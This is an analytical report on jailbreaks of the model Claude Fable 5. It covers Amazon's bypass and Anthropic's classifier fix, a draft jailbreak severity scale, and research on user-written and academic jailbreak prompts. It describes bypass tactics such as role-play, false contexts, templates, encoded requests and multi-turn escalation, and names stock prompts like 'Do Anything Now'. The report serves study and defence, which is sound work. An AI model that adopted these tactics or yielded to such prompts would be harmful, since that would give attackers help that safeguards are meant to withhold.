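The technical change was a new classifier trained to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. According to the company, researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

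The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Fable 5 can still find the flaws, as Tom's Hardware noted when the model returned, because the classifier detects the request and sends it to Opus 4.8 without changing Fable 5 itself.

Sending the request to Opus 4.8 also did little to keep this help from an attacker, because Anthropic's tests had shown that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws and produce the same exploit. The new classifier could make a real difference only on harder tasks that Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, and Amazon's report did not demonstrate any such tasks.

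The benefit was uncertain, and Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more. Even a small increase could affect many people because coding is a common use. If programmers sent Fable 5 ten million requests a day, blocking another 0.2% of them would send 20,000 more to the weaker model.

Moussouris had predicted that any repair would weaken the model for defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argues that it did, and that most affected organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos 5. If a fix means stopping the reported technique, she was wrong to say that the behaviour could not meaningfully be fixed. The repair does appear to have weakened the model for defenders, as she predicted, although how much remains unknown.

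Anthropic later relaxed part of the policy by permitting vulnerability discovery in Fable 5.1. Much of the help that Amazon's researchers had needed a bypass to get then became available on request. This fits Anthropic's view that most of what the researchers obtained was low-risk. It also suggests that the June repair was partly a temporary concession to the government.

### Whether the reports contradicted the earlier tests

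Before the release, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. Amazon's technique is consistent with that statement because, on the available evidence, it was not universal. It got help with finding flaws and one exploit demonstration, but nobody showed that it also worked for building ransomware, breaking into a network or other prohibited tasks.

Testers had found several narrow jailbreaks before the release, and ALICE's finding of inconsistent blocking on borderline requests nearly predicted Amazon's result. An earlier version of Anthropic's defences had shown the same pattern. Testers made 198,000 attempts on that version and found narrower jailbreaks but no universal one, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

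Much of the apparent contradiction came from how people described the evidence.

| Event | What the evidence covered | What its source claimed | How others described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before release | Attacks by people and automated systems, some of which worked on particular tasks | No universal jailbreak found | Guardrails to "ensure" the model can't create cyberattacks (Schneier on Security) |
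| Pliny's posts | Screenshots of answers on several sensitive subjects | Fable 5 "liberated" | The event that led to the shutdown (0DIN) |
| Amazon's report | Known and planted flaws, and one exploit demonstration | A bypass that gave access to restricted information on cyberattacks | A jailbreak of Mythos (an official quoted by Axios) |

Each description in the last column goes further than the evidence. Several commenters on the Schneier on Security post attributed the bypass it reported to Pliny, but Anthropic says the export controls followed Amazon's report. Someone who combined the two stories could easily conclude that a hacker had unlocked Mythos 5 for the public, which neither set of evidence showed.

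Anthropic's wording probably contributed to the confusion. "No universal jailbreak" has a precise meaning to specialists, but most people would take it to mean that nobody could get past the safeguards. CyberScoop pointed out on launch day that Anthropic's announcement did not specify whether testers had found partial jailbreaks. Anthropic described some in its longer technical documents, which far fewer people read. Amazon's finding would have been much less surprising if Anthropic had stated the number and severity of these jailbreaks beside the headline claim.

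The June reports still added to the earlier tests by showing that a simple request could get past the safeguards at the boundary between defensive and offensive work, where testers looking for complete attacks had less reason to search. Anthropic had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very hard to produce, and Amazon's was narrow and apparently easy to produce.

### Claims after the return

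A claim dated July 24 was potentially more serious because it concerned a universal technique, but the details were withheld. Keeping a working attack private can be responsible, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the technique works across many harmful tasks or produces useful answers. The claim gives Anthropic reason to investigate, but without confirmation from the company or an independent tester, it is weak evidence that a universal jailbreak existed.

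Five days later, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to get each of four leading models to help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000, and both models withstood every attack it tried.

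This result suggests that a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 was not cheap or easy to find with FAR.AI's methods. A cost of $14,000 would deter most individuals, but a criminal group expecting to earn millions from an attack could easily afford it. The result doesn't refute the July 24 claim, since the withheld technique could differ from anything FAR.AI tried.

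## How the severity of a reported bypass is rated

People call a model "jailbroken" whether it has written something rude or given an expert real help with an attack on a power grid, so a government can't tell from the word alone whether to ignore a report or demand that the company withdraw the model. During the June dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic and US officials had no agreed way to describe how serious Amazon's finding was. When the model returned in July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so that companies and governments could discuss them in the same terms.

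### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorted jailbreaks into three rough categories: minor, narrow harmful, and universal. Minor jailbreaks reach only into the safety margin. Narrow harmful ones unblock one or a few dangerous tasks, such as writing part of a ransomware program.

The labels "universal" and "narrow" help sort jailbreaks at first, but they don't reliably rank danger. A universal jailbreak of a weak model might produce only what is in a textbook, while a narrow jailbreak of a strong model could reveal an unknown flaw in software that millions of companies use. Raters therefore have to assess how many tasks a jailbreak unblocks separately from how much it helps with each.

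The labels also depend on how the developer separates harmful requests from the margin. For Fable 5, Anthropic based this separation on the four classes of cyber use described earlier. The table gives further examples from July 2026.

| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Spyware, sabotage of water or power systems, hijacking of internet routing | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Password theft, spreading through a network after a break-in, security tests of payment systems | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to trusted users |
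| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, testing encryption protocols for research | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Repairing known flaws, analysing malware, responding to an intrusion | Allow |

Some prohibited activities have legitimate uses. For example, defenders regularly practise evading antivirus software to check whether their own systems would detect the attempt. Anthropic prohibits help with this because it considers the potential harm high and often sees the same methods in real attacks.

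Finding a vulnerability is classed as low-risk if other widely available models or tools could find the same flaw, and high-risk if they could not. This policy makes sense but is hard for a classifier to apply, because nobody may know how well hidden a flaw is until the model has found it. Two users could send identical requests about different programs, and only one would turn out to be high-risk.

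The classes also leave out some crimes that involve computers, such as fraud without malware and theft from cryptocurrency wallets. These are outside the scope of these classifiers, although other classifiers cover some such subjects. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompt and doesn't try to stop people from extracting it, so the part of Pliny the Liberator's June claim about extracting the prompt would not count as a cybersecurity failure.

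### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic's draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A grader scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level.

| Axis | What the grader considers | Lowest score | Highest score |
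|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | No gain | Work at an expert's level, or a large saving of experts' time, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many different offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the known technique into a working attack | The user does most of the work | The model does most of the work |
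| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public, or almost as easy to find |

Capability gain concerns expertise in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization concerns expertise in using language models. A jailbreak that takes weeks of careful prompting but saves a professional attacker months of work would score high on capability gain and low on ease. A one-sentence prompt that anyone can paste into a chat to get a beginner's hacking lesson would score low on capability gain and high on ease.

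The quality of the answers affects capability gain too. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible flaws and only three are real, the attacker needs the skill to pick out those three. The draft lowers the score in such cases because the model hasn't replaced the attacker's own judgement.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, an attack that slips commands to a database through a website's input, is rated CJS-0 because common tutorials contain the same material.

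Adding the scores fits a scale whose levels grow by multiples. Suppose, for illustration, that each point doubles the risk:

risk = 2^(gain + breadth + ease + discoverability)

If each point doubles the severity, adding the scores on the four axes is the same as multiplying four separate factors, one for each axis. A jailbreak with three more points in total would be eight times as serious.

If capability gain is zero, Anthropic's rule is to stop scoring and rate the finding CJS-0, whatever the other scores would have been. Capability gain has a maximum score of 4. If the other axes had the same maximum, then under a plain sum, a well-known, effortless and universal trick that gave attackers nothing new would score 0 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 12, as much as a jailbreak that scored 3 on every axis.

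Under the rule, the rating depends heavily on whether a grader scores capability gain as 0 or 1. On the same assumption, the trick would score 13 if a grader decided that it helped attackers slightly. That total could be reasonable, since a small gain for thousands of people may cause more harm than a large gain for one. But a small disagreement about capability gain could move a jailbreak from the bottom of the scale to near the top.

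Graders can raise the level calculated from the scores if they think the rubric understates the danger, but they can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous in itself, nobody can repair the weakness soon, or the jailbreak becomes materially worse when combined with other unrepaired ones. This rule prevents a company from arguing down an embarrassing level after calculating it, although the company could still choose low scores at the start.

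A jailbreak's discoverability score can change even if the jailbreak and the model do not. A technique reported in confidence may score 0, then get the full score once someone posts it online. These scores fairly describe the immediate danger, but a low one could make a serious private report look less urgent than it is, especially if other people are close to finding the same technique.

### Log4Shell at two dates

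Anthropic applies the scale to its example of Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw was in Log4j, a logging component used in a huge number of programs. A jailbreak that finds it would score high for capability gain just before the flaw was disclosed in December 2021, when it would have given an attacker a great deal of uplift. The same jailbreak would give no uplift today.

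Breadth would be 0 if the technique worked only on this one flaw. Discoverability would also be 0 if a trusted tester reported the technique privately. These zeros would keep the total down, but the graders could then raise the level. Anthropic gives a new and critical flaw in widely deployed software as an example of an output that may justify raising it.

Today the same answer from a jailbroken model would be rated CJS-0, and the grader wouldn't need to consider how easy the jailbreak was or whether it was public.

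A severity level therefore means little without a date. Scanners for Log4Shell appeared within days of its disclosure, so a rating made at disclosure would have been badly out of date by the end of December 2021. A flaw rated CJS-0 can still do harm, because an organisation that never repaired its copy of Log4j remains exposed.

### Rating Amazon's finding

Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 is a good test of the scale because much of the evidence is public. The scores below are inferred from the facts in the previous section and are not official ratings.

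| Axis | Evidence | Inferred score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Many weaker models found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit | 0 |
| Breadth | The technique worked on several known and planted flaws and produced one exploit | Low, but above 0 |
| Ease of weaponization | The researchers needed only to change their request, but nobody showed a complete attack | Uncertain, perhaps medium |
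| Discoverability | Amazon found the technique within days of the release but reported it privately | Uncertain, perhaps medium |

The first score settles the result as CJS-0. The other three would matter only if the technique also gave attackers some new ability.

Anthropic's published comparison used only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it remains unknown whether the technique lets Fable 5 find flaws that otherwise only Mythos-class models can find. If it does, the capability gain might be 3 or 4, and the finding could reach one of the upper levels. A grader should therefore try a technique on harder tasks before scoring it as zero.

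The exploit also shows that a request's class doesn't determine a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic blocks the class of request involved, but the exploit gave an attacker nothing new. Fixing the weakness would still be sensible, because a classifier that misses an easy exploit may also miss a difficult one.

### CVSS and other schemes

Security teams have rated ordinary software flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) since 2005. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that when a class of security problem will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard way to discuss severity so they can decide what to deal with first. Anthropic's five severity levels have the same names as those in CVSS.

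CVSS gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10 that depends on how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, and how much it could damage the affected system's data or operation. The score doesn't depend on what other tools attackers have. Log4Shell still has the maximum score of 10 it got in 2021, while a jailbreak that reveals Log4Shell has dropped to CJS-0.

Software flaws are also easier to rate consistently than jailbreaks, because a second team can install the affected version of a program and check the first team's work. Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic controls, and the company can change the classifiers at any time, so an outsider may be unable to repeat last month's jailbreak. A useful rating should therefore record the date, the model, the form of access and the safeguards that were active.

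Security teams also learned that a severity score alone is a poor guide to priorities, because attackers never use most known flaws. To set priorities, teams can also use the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw in the next 30 days, and Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), which uses a series of questions to help an organisation reach a decision, such as acting immediately or waiting. CJS partly accounts for likelihood through discoverability and ease of weaponization, but a government and a company could agree that a jailbreak is CJS-3 and still disagree about whether to withdraw the model.

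The bug-bounty company 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* scores jailbreak techniques from 0 to 10 based on how widely they work, how flexible they are and how dangerous their output is. The company's *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes automated modules that score each response from 0 to 100 by how much prohibited content it contains. These results feed into the overall score. For some subjects, a response must score at least 70% to qualify for a bounty.

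0DIN's method is quicker and more repeatable than asking experts to judge uplift, and it covers illicit drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright violations. But its modules can detect only content that their designers anticipated, and a response can score highly by repeating information anyone could find in a library. The method is better than CJS for comparing many techniques, but CJS is better for deciding whether a particular technique gives attackers something new.

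Other schemes answer narrower questions:

- Microsoft's severity classification for AI systems covers flaws such as prompt injection, and rates them largely by what an attacker could do to other people, such as stealing their data.
- OpenAI's 2025 biology bounty for GPT-5 offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get answers to all ten of its test questions, and $10,000 for the first set of separate jailbreaks to do so. The prizes put a price on breadth, but they don't measure how much the answers would help someone.
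- MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, is a taxonomy of techniques and doesn't rate consequences. It lists jailbreaking as a technique whether the result is an insult or working ransomware.

A taxonomy of bypass techniques helps a developer work out which safeguard to repair, but not how urgent the repair is.

The main development since July is a proposal from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Forum proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes.

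### Who does the rating

An obvious objection to CJS is that Anthropic drafted it just after a dispute in which a low rating would have helped the company. Amazon's finding is rated CJS-0 because of the rule about zero capability gain. Developers also have a record of disputing reports. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that developers listen to FAR.AI but contest the severity of its findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act.

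Anthropic worked on the draft with partners in Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders, and asked academics, governments and others for criticism. Published criteria also let outsiders calculate their own scores and challenge the company's. Both are advantages over a private judgement, but outsiders can check a score only if they have the evidence behind it, and developers have good reasons not to disclose working jailbreaks.

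Moving the scale to the Frontier Model Forum would only partly solve this problem. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all of which develop models. These companies might rate their competitors' failures more strictly than their own, but they all have an interest in keeping ratings low.

Governments could do the rating instead, though that wouldn't necessarily make it more open. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities and decided not to release it publicly. A better arrangement would be for several independent graders to score the same confidential evidence and publish how closely they agreed. If they often split between 0 and 1 on capability gain, the rubric would need more work before anyone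 based a shutdown on it.

### The moving baseline

When severity is measured by uplift over existing tools, one company's weak safeguards can lower the rated severity of another company's failures, at least on tasks that both models can do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that attackers could break Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each in FAR.AI's July test, which Fable 5 withstood. If a criminal can already get some dangerous help from a poorly protected model for $300, a jailbreak of Fable 5 that provides the same help adds little.

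Measuring a jailbreak's capability gain against existing tools can be circular. Suppose two companies' models can both write a dangerous exploit when jailbroken, and no other tool can. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both jailbreaks have zero capability gain and are rated CJS-0, even though attackers now have an ability that neither company wanted to release. Anthropic's baseline includes "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it is unclear whether that covers a competitor's jailbroken model. The simplest fix would be to compare a jailbreak only with what other models do when their safeguards are working.

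Even without jailbroken competing models, the baseline rises as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) discusses this problem for risk assessments in general. A fixed baseline is consistent but could hold back a careful developer while others continue with weaker safeguards, whereas one that moves responds to changing conditions but may allow gradual "risk creep".

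Suppose jailbreaking each new model gives an attacker 20% more capability than the best tool already available, and graders consider 20% a small gain. After ten such models, the attacker's capability has grown by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6, even though no jailbreak along the way received a high score for capability gain.

A moving baseline, which measures how much a bypass helps attackers beyond what today's tools offer, is right for deciding whether to withdraw one model, since withdrawal does little good if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in January 2025, is better for judging whether the industry as a whole is becoming more dangerous. Graders could report the gain over each.

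### Combined findings and other kinds of harm

Several narrow jailbreaks can also add up to a serious one. If an attack takes five steps and an attacker has a separate jailbreak for every step, each one might score low on breadth even though together they unblock the whole attack. The draft allows graders to raise a level for this reason, but they can do so only if they know about the other jailbreaks, which may be held by different researchers or criminals.

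Testing every combination of jailbreaks would also soon become impractical as their number grows. 0DIN reported that its 11 jailbreaks of Fable 5 were all known before the launch and worked on the first day. Those 11 can form 55 pairs and 165 groups of three. Graders could concentrate on combinations of jailbreaks that unblock neighbouring steps of the same attack.

The rule about zero capability gain makes combinations of jailbreaks harder to rate. Existing tools may be able to do each step, so each jailbreak is CJS-0 on its own, but a model that carries out all the steps without an expert could still provide uplift. The draft doesn't make clear whether graders can raise a finding's rating once scoring has stopped at zero. They could avoid the problem by scoring the whole chain as a single jailbreak.

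CJS covers only cyber misuse. Anthropic also opened a reporting programme on HackerOne for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, while reports about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons go through separate bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI. A government would still have no common scale for comparing a cyber jailbreak with a biological one.

Starting with cybersecurity is reasonable because graders can often run an exploit safely and test whether another model can write it. They can't safely test instructions for growing a pathogen this way, so they would have to rely much more on expert opinion and indirect experiments. The ratings for breadth and discoverability would transfer to biology fairly easily, but the rating for capability gain would be far more uncertain, and mistakenly setting it to zero could do much more harm.

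## Bypass prompts written by ordinary users, compared with academic attacks

A bypass gets a severity rating only if someone reports it, and people who get past a refusal in a private chat rarely have a reason to. Researchers have studied these attempts by surveying users, interviewing enthusiasts, and collecting prompts from forums and chat logs. Most of the shared prompts they collected date from 2023, when safeguards were much easier to bypass, so the studies are better evidence of what people try than of what works today.

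### Who tries to get past a refusal

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a survey of UK adults from June and July 2024. In a nearly representative sample of 3,270 people, 36% used a chatbot at least once a week, and 906 of these regular users gave usable answers. Of the 834 who answered the questions about refusals, 231 (28%) had tried at least once to get something that a chatbot had refused to provide, or about two-thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. The figures imply that roughly one UK adult in ten had tried this by mid-2024.

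Their motives split almost evenly between entertainment, testing the chatbot's limits and getting specific information, and many people named more than one. One respondent was writing a book with a gory scene, and another thought the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. Both count as jailbreakers under the survey's broad definition. "Specific information" could cover a question about poisons from either a novelist or someone planning a poisoning, and the survey had no question about whether the attempts worked. The 28% figure is good evidence that many people try to get around refusals, but it doesn't show how many get dangerous help.

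Enthusiasts give similar reasons. In *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. The researchers approached the most active participants in online discussions and asked each one for more names. The interviewees included senior scientists, an artist and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. They worked by hand, borrowed ideas from one another and acted mainly out of curiosity and for fun. The researchers define the activity as non-malicious, but their recruitment method made that result likely, since a fraudster has little reason to post methods publicly or agree to a recorded interview.

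*Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes a more protective motive. Some social media users try to jailbreak accounts they suspect are bots, hoping the replies will reveal that the accounts are automated.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) tested 92 people from varied backgrounds. Participants without technical training could jailbreak the models of the time, though those who rated their own knowledge highly tended to succeed more often.

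### What users write

Much of the research on user-written prompts builds on a collection that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) presented in *Do Anything Now*. The title comes from an early prompt that asked ChatGPT to play a character with no rules. The collection contains 15,140 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, gathered from Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Users of those platforms had identified 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

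Many of the jailbreaks relied on role-play. Others supplied a false context, such as a fictional world or a special mode with fewer restrictions. A single prompt often combined several of these techniques. The average jailbreak was about 1.5 times as long as other shared prompts. Many were templates, so a reader could insert a request and use one without understanding why it might work.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 79% did so only once. But 28 accounts kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days, and one Discord user shared 36 prompts over 250 days.

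Prompts that people choose to share may differ from those they type in ordinary chats. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) therefore searched two large public collections of chat logs. They took opening messages that an automated moderation tool had flagged, sent them to a lightly protected open-weight model, and kept about 16,850 that produced responses another classifier judged harmful. They identified 35 tactics by hand, then used GPT-4 to label the remaining prompts. This produced about 105,000 uses of tactics, which they grouped into 5,688 clusters.

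The 5,700 tactics aren't necessarily separate weaknesses, since some are small matters of style, such as adding a disclaimer or making the request humorous. The filter also tested each message on a weak substitute model, so a message that passed may have failed against the chatbot the user was talking to. Users combined about six tactics per message, compared with four or five for three automated rewriting methods.

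In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025), Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian analyzed 2.2 million conversations from six collections, including ones from public chatbots and two hacking events. They found that jailbreak attempts were barely more complex than ordinary chats, and argue that users' attacks can only become as sophisticated as human ingenuity allows.

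Their definition of a jailbreak is too weak to support that conclusion. They counted a conversation as an attempt if the user's messages scored as toxic, and as a success if the chatbot's replies did too. This method would treat a polite request for working malware as a normal chat and an exchange of insults as a successful jailbreak. The result may mostly show that toxic conversations are about as complex as non-toxic ones.

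None of these collections is a good record of gradual escalation, in which a user starts with something harmless and moves towards the real request over several messages. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which 48 master's students in Rome each spent up to two hours attacking a small Italian model. They produced 1,364 conversations averaging three adversarial messages each, and the researchers labelled the tactics by hand. Unusually, the set includes failed attempts. But the students were working on assigned tasks, some of them far from ordinary misuse. Success was easy to check when the task was to get the model to reveal a hidden word, but much more a matter of judgement when it was to elicit gender bias.

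### How long shared prompts keep working

Shen and colleagues grouped similar prompts into 131 families. About 90% of the families were small and circulated for an average of 42 days, compared with 208 days for the larger ones. People can go on sharing a prompt after it has stopped working, so the researchers also tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They used 390 questions that OpenAI's policies covered and asked each question five times with each prompt. A response counted as a success only if it answered the question, not if it just described the topic.

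| GPT-3.5 version | Plain question | Average shared prompt | Best shared prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41% | 69% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41% | 67% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 42% | 10% | 48% |

The plain questions got answers so often because some were hardly dangerous. The March version answered 97% of those about political lobbying without any jailbreak. The shared prompts made far more difference on questions about illegal activity, raising the answer rate from 5% to 52%.

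By November, a typical shared prompt worked less often than asking directly. The new version refused even to add 1 and 1 when the sum came inside one of these prompts, which suggests that OpenAI had trained the system to recognise the prompts themselves. Small changes of wording raised the best prompt's success rate from 48% to 86%. One prompt from outside the large families still worked 87% of the time unchanged, perhaps because it had attracted less attention. Some Discord users seem to have understood that attention could get a prompt blocked, since they asked others not to post their prompts on public sites.

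Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured the same ageing from the defender's side in *JailbreaksOverTime*. They assembled 3,900 jailbreak examples and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own labels prevented most of this decline, so new prompts must have resembled older ones fairly closely.

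The real change was probably somewhat faster. Many of the examples came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a site where users voted for prompts that worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues sampled the site's prompts in proportion to their votes, so popular old ones could appear repeatedly. They also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector.

General bypass techniques have kept working much longer than individual prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested known single-message attacks on eight open-weight models and found role-play and template prompts among the most effective. The attacks raised the overall rate of unsafe responses from 11.1% to 18.7%, although three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to plain requests. Templates can be much less effective against commercial models, as Franco's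 tests of Fable 5 showed.

### People and automated attacks on the same models

Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, commissioned people to attack models that resisted automated attacks. The models were versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B with four different defences. Up to three people attempted each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes per person. A jailbreak counted only if the attacker, a reviewer and a language model all judged it successful.

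On three of the defences, people succeeded 20 to 65 percentage points more often than six automated attacks combined. On the fourth, people succeeded 70% of the time, while its developers had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks under somewhat different conditions.

This is strong evidence that a low score against automated attacks doesn't guarantee safety against people. It is weaker evidence that people are better attackers, because the human attackers could hold a whole conversation while the automated attacks had a single turn, and about 92% of the human successes took more than one turn. The human attackers also weren't ordinary users, since most had tested at least three leading models before release, and the defences had no separate classifiers. Still, the average successful attack took only 13 to 17 minutes, which a casual user could easily spend.

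Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, found the opposite. They analysed 214,271 attempts made by 1,674 users between February 2024 and March 2025 on Crucible, a site where users solve puzzles by attacking a language model, often to extract a secret. The site's software checked each solution. People who automated at least some of their work solved a puzzle 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked entirely by hand.

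Automated sessions averaged 472 attempts and manual ones eight, so the extra attempts could easily explain why automated sessions succeeded more often. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, a session of eight attempts would succeed 4% of the time and a session of 472 would succeed 91% of the time. The real gap was much smaller. Many automated attempts probably repeated an idea that could never work, and people also tend to automate only when a puzzle is too hard to solve by hand.

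Li and colleagues ran published automated attacks at their default settings, while Crucible's users could write a script for one puzzle and revise it when it failed. The ability to adapt seems to matter more than whether a person or a program sends the messages. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which included a competition with $20,000 in prizes, describes people as often the most effective attackers, especially when a defence changes or depends on context.

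In a third comparison, Jiang and colleagues used a language model to turn users' tactics into new prompts. Against GPT-4, these succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 79% for an automated rewriting attack. The difference was larger when the researchers looked for several different jailbreaks for the same request, where the users' tactics scored 60% and the rewriting attack 45%. Users' prompts may therefore be most useful to testers as a source of variety.

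### Feature by feature

The table compares typical academic attacks with attempts by ordinary users.

| Feature | Academic attacks | Ordinary users' attempts | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | To measure or improve a method on a fixed list of requests | Fun, curiosity or a particular answer | Grosse and Ebert for users; inference for academics |
| Knowledge of the system | Sometimes includes the model's weights | The model's replies and other users' tips | Two of the six automated attacks that Li and colleagues ran needed the weights; inference for users |
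| Number of attempts | One to several hundred per request | Probably a handful | Mulla and colleagues found eight per manual session; inference for ordinary chats |
| Automation | Common | Rare | Mulla and colleagues found it in about 5% of cases, among people who had chosen to practise attacks |
| Readability | From natural language to gibberish | Mostly natural language | Jiang and colleagues measured prompts built from users' tactics |
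| Risk of a ban | None on a downloaded model | Real on a company's service | Inference |
| How success is checked | A judge model, sometimes with human review | The user's impression, or votes | Li and colleagues for academics; Piet and colleagues for votes |
| What is published | Methods and success rates, often with prompts | Prompts that someone believes work | Shen and colleagues for users; Maple and colleagues are an exception and withhold their prompts |

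The readability figures use perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a language model. Prompts built from users' tactics scored 8.7, while an automated attack that searches for effective strings of characters scored 4,063. A filter that flags strange text could catch the second kind. But not all academic attacks produce strange text, since the automated rewriting attack scored 9.4.

Experienced red-teamers are a third group. They supplied most of the 28 jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, and had developed them against deployed safeguards. Like forum prompts, these jailbreaks are reusable templates, but 19 of the 28 disguise the request and the answer in a code. That could help them get past classifiers as well as refusals, so the role-play prompts on forums are probably a poor guide to what skilled attackers use.

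### What the collections leave out

Researchers still test new defences on prompts from 2023. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) uses all 1,405 jailbreaks from the "Do Anything Now" collection, and *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) draws its 100 test jailbreaks from the same source. A defence that does well on them may only recognise wording that developers dealt with years ago. Larger collections don't necessarily help. *SoK* (2025) combines 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, but they come from earlier research, and some came from attack methods rather than users.

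Public data also miss the people who have most reason to hide. *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that anonymous public chat platforms typically have a higher rate of jailbreak attempts than commercial services such as ChatGPT, so researchers can't apply the rate in public logs to ordinary customers. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study with 22 interviews, also notes that companies often keep their red-teaming confidential and that academics usually keep theirs confidential until they publish.

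Posters can gain attention by claiming that a prompt works, whether or not it does, and commenters often discuss whether shared jailbreaks work. The label "jailbreak" can also be wrong. Three people checked a sample of 400 prompts for Shen and colleagues and agreed with one another almost perfectly, but Piet and colleagues later found the collection's labels inaccurate and had to redo many by hand. The checkers' agreement doesn't show that the original users had tagged their prompts correctly.

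Failed attempts are the largest gap, because people seldom post them. Crucible recorded every attempt, and only 2% succeeded. If its users had posted only their successes, a researcher would have found the 4,214 working attacks but none of the 210,057 failures, and would have missed the 41% of users who never solved a puzzle.

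## Misuse documented in company investigations

Public collections of jailbreak prompts leave out most prompts written by people with a serious reason to hide. AI companies can see some of what those people do because they keep records of how customers use their models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish accounts of the misuse they find, and these accounts are the best available evidence of how criminals and governments get harmful help from released models.

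### How a case reaches publication

An investigation may begin with an automated flag, but many begin with a lead from another source. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools, its enforcement team, outside partners and public sources as sources of leads. Investigators then review the activity, identify the person or group behind it if they can, and ban the accounts. They also share their findings so that colleagues can improve the safeguards.

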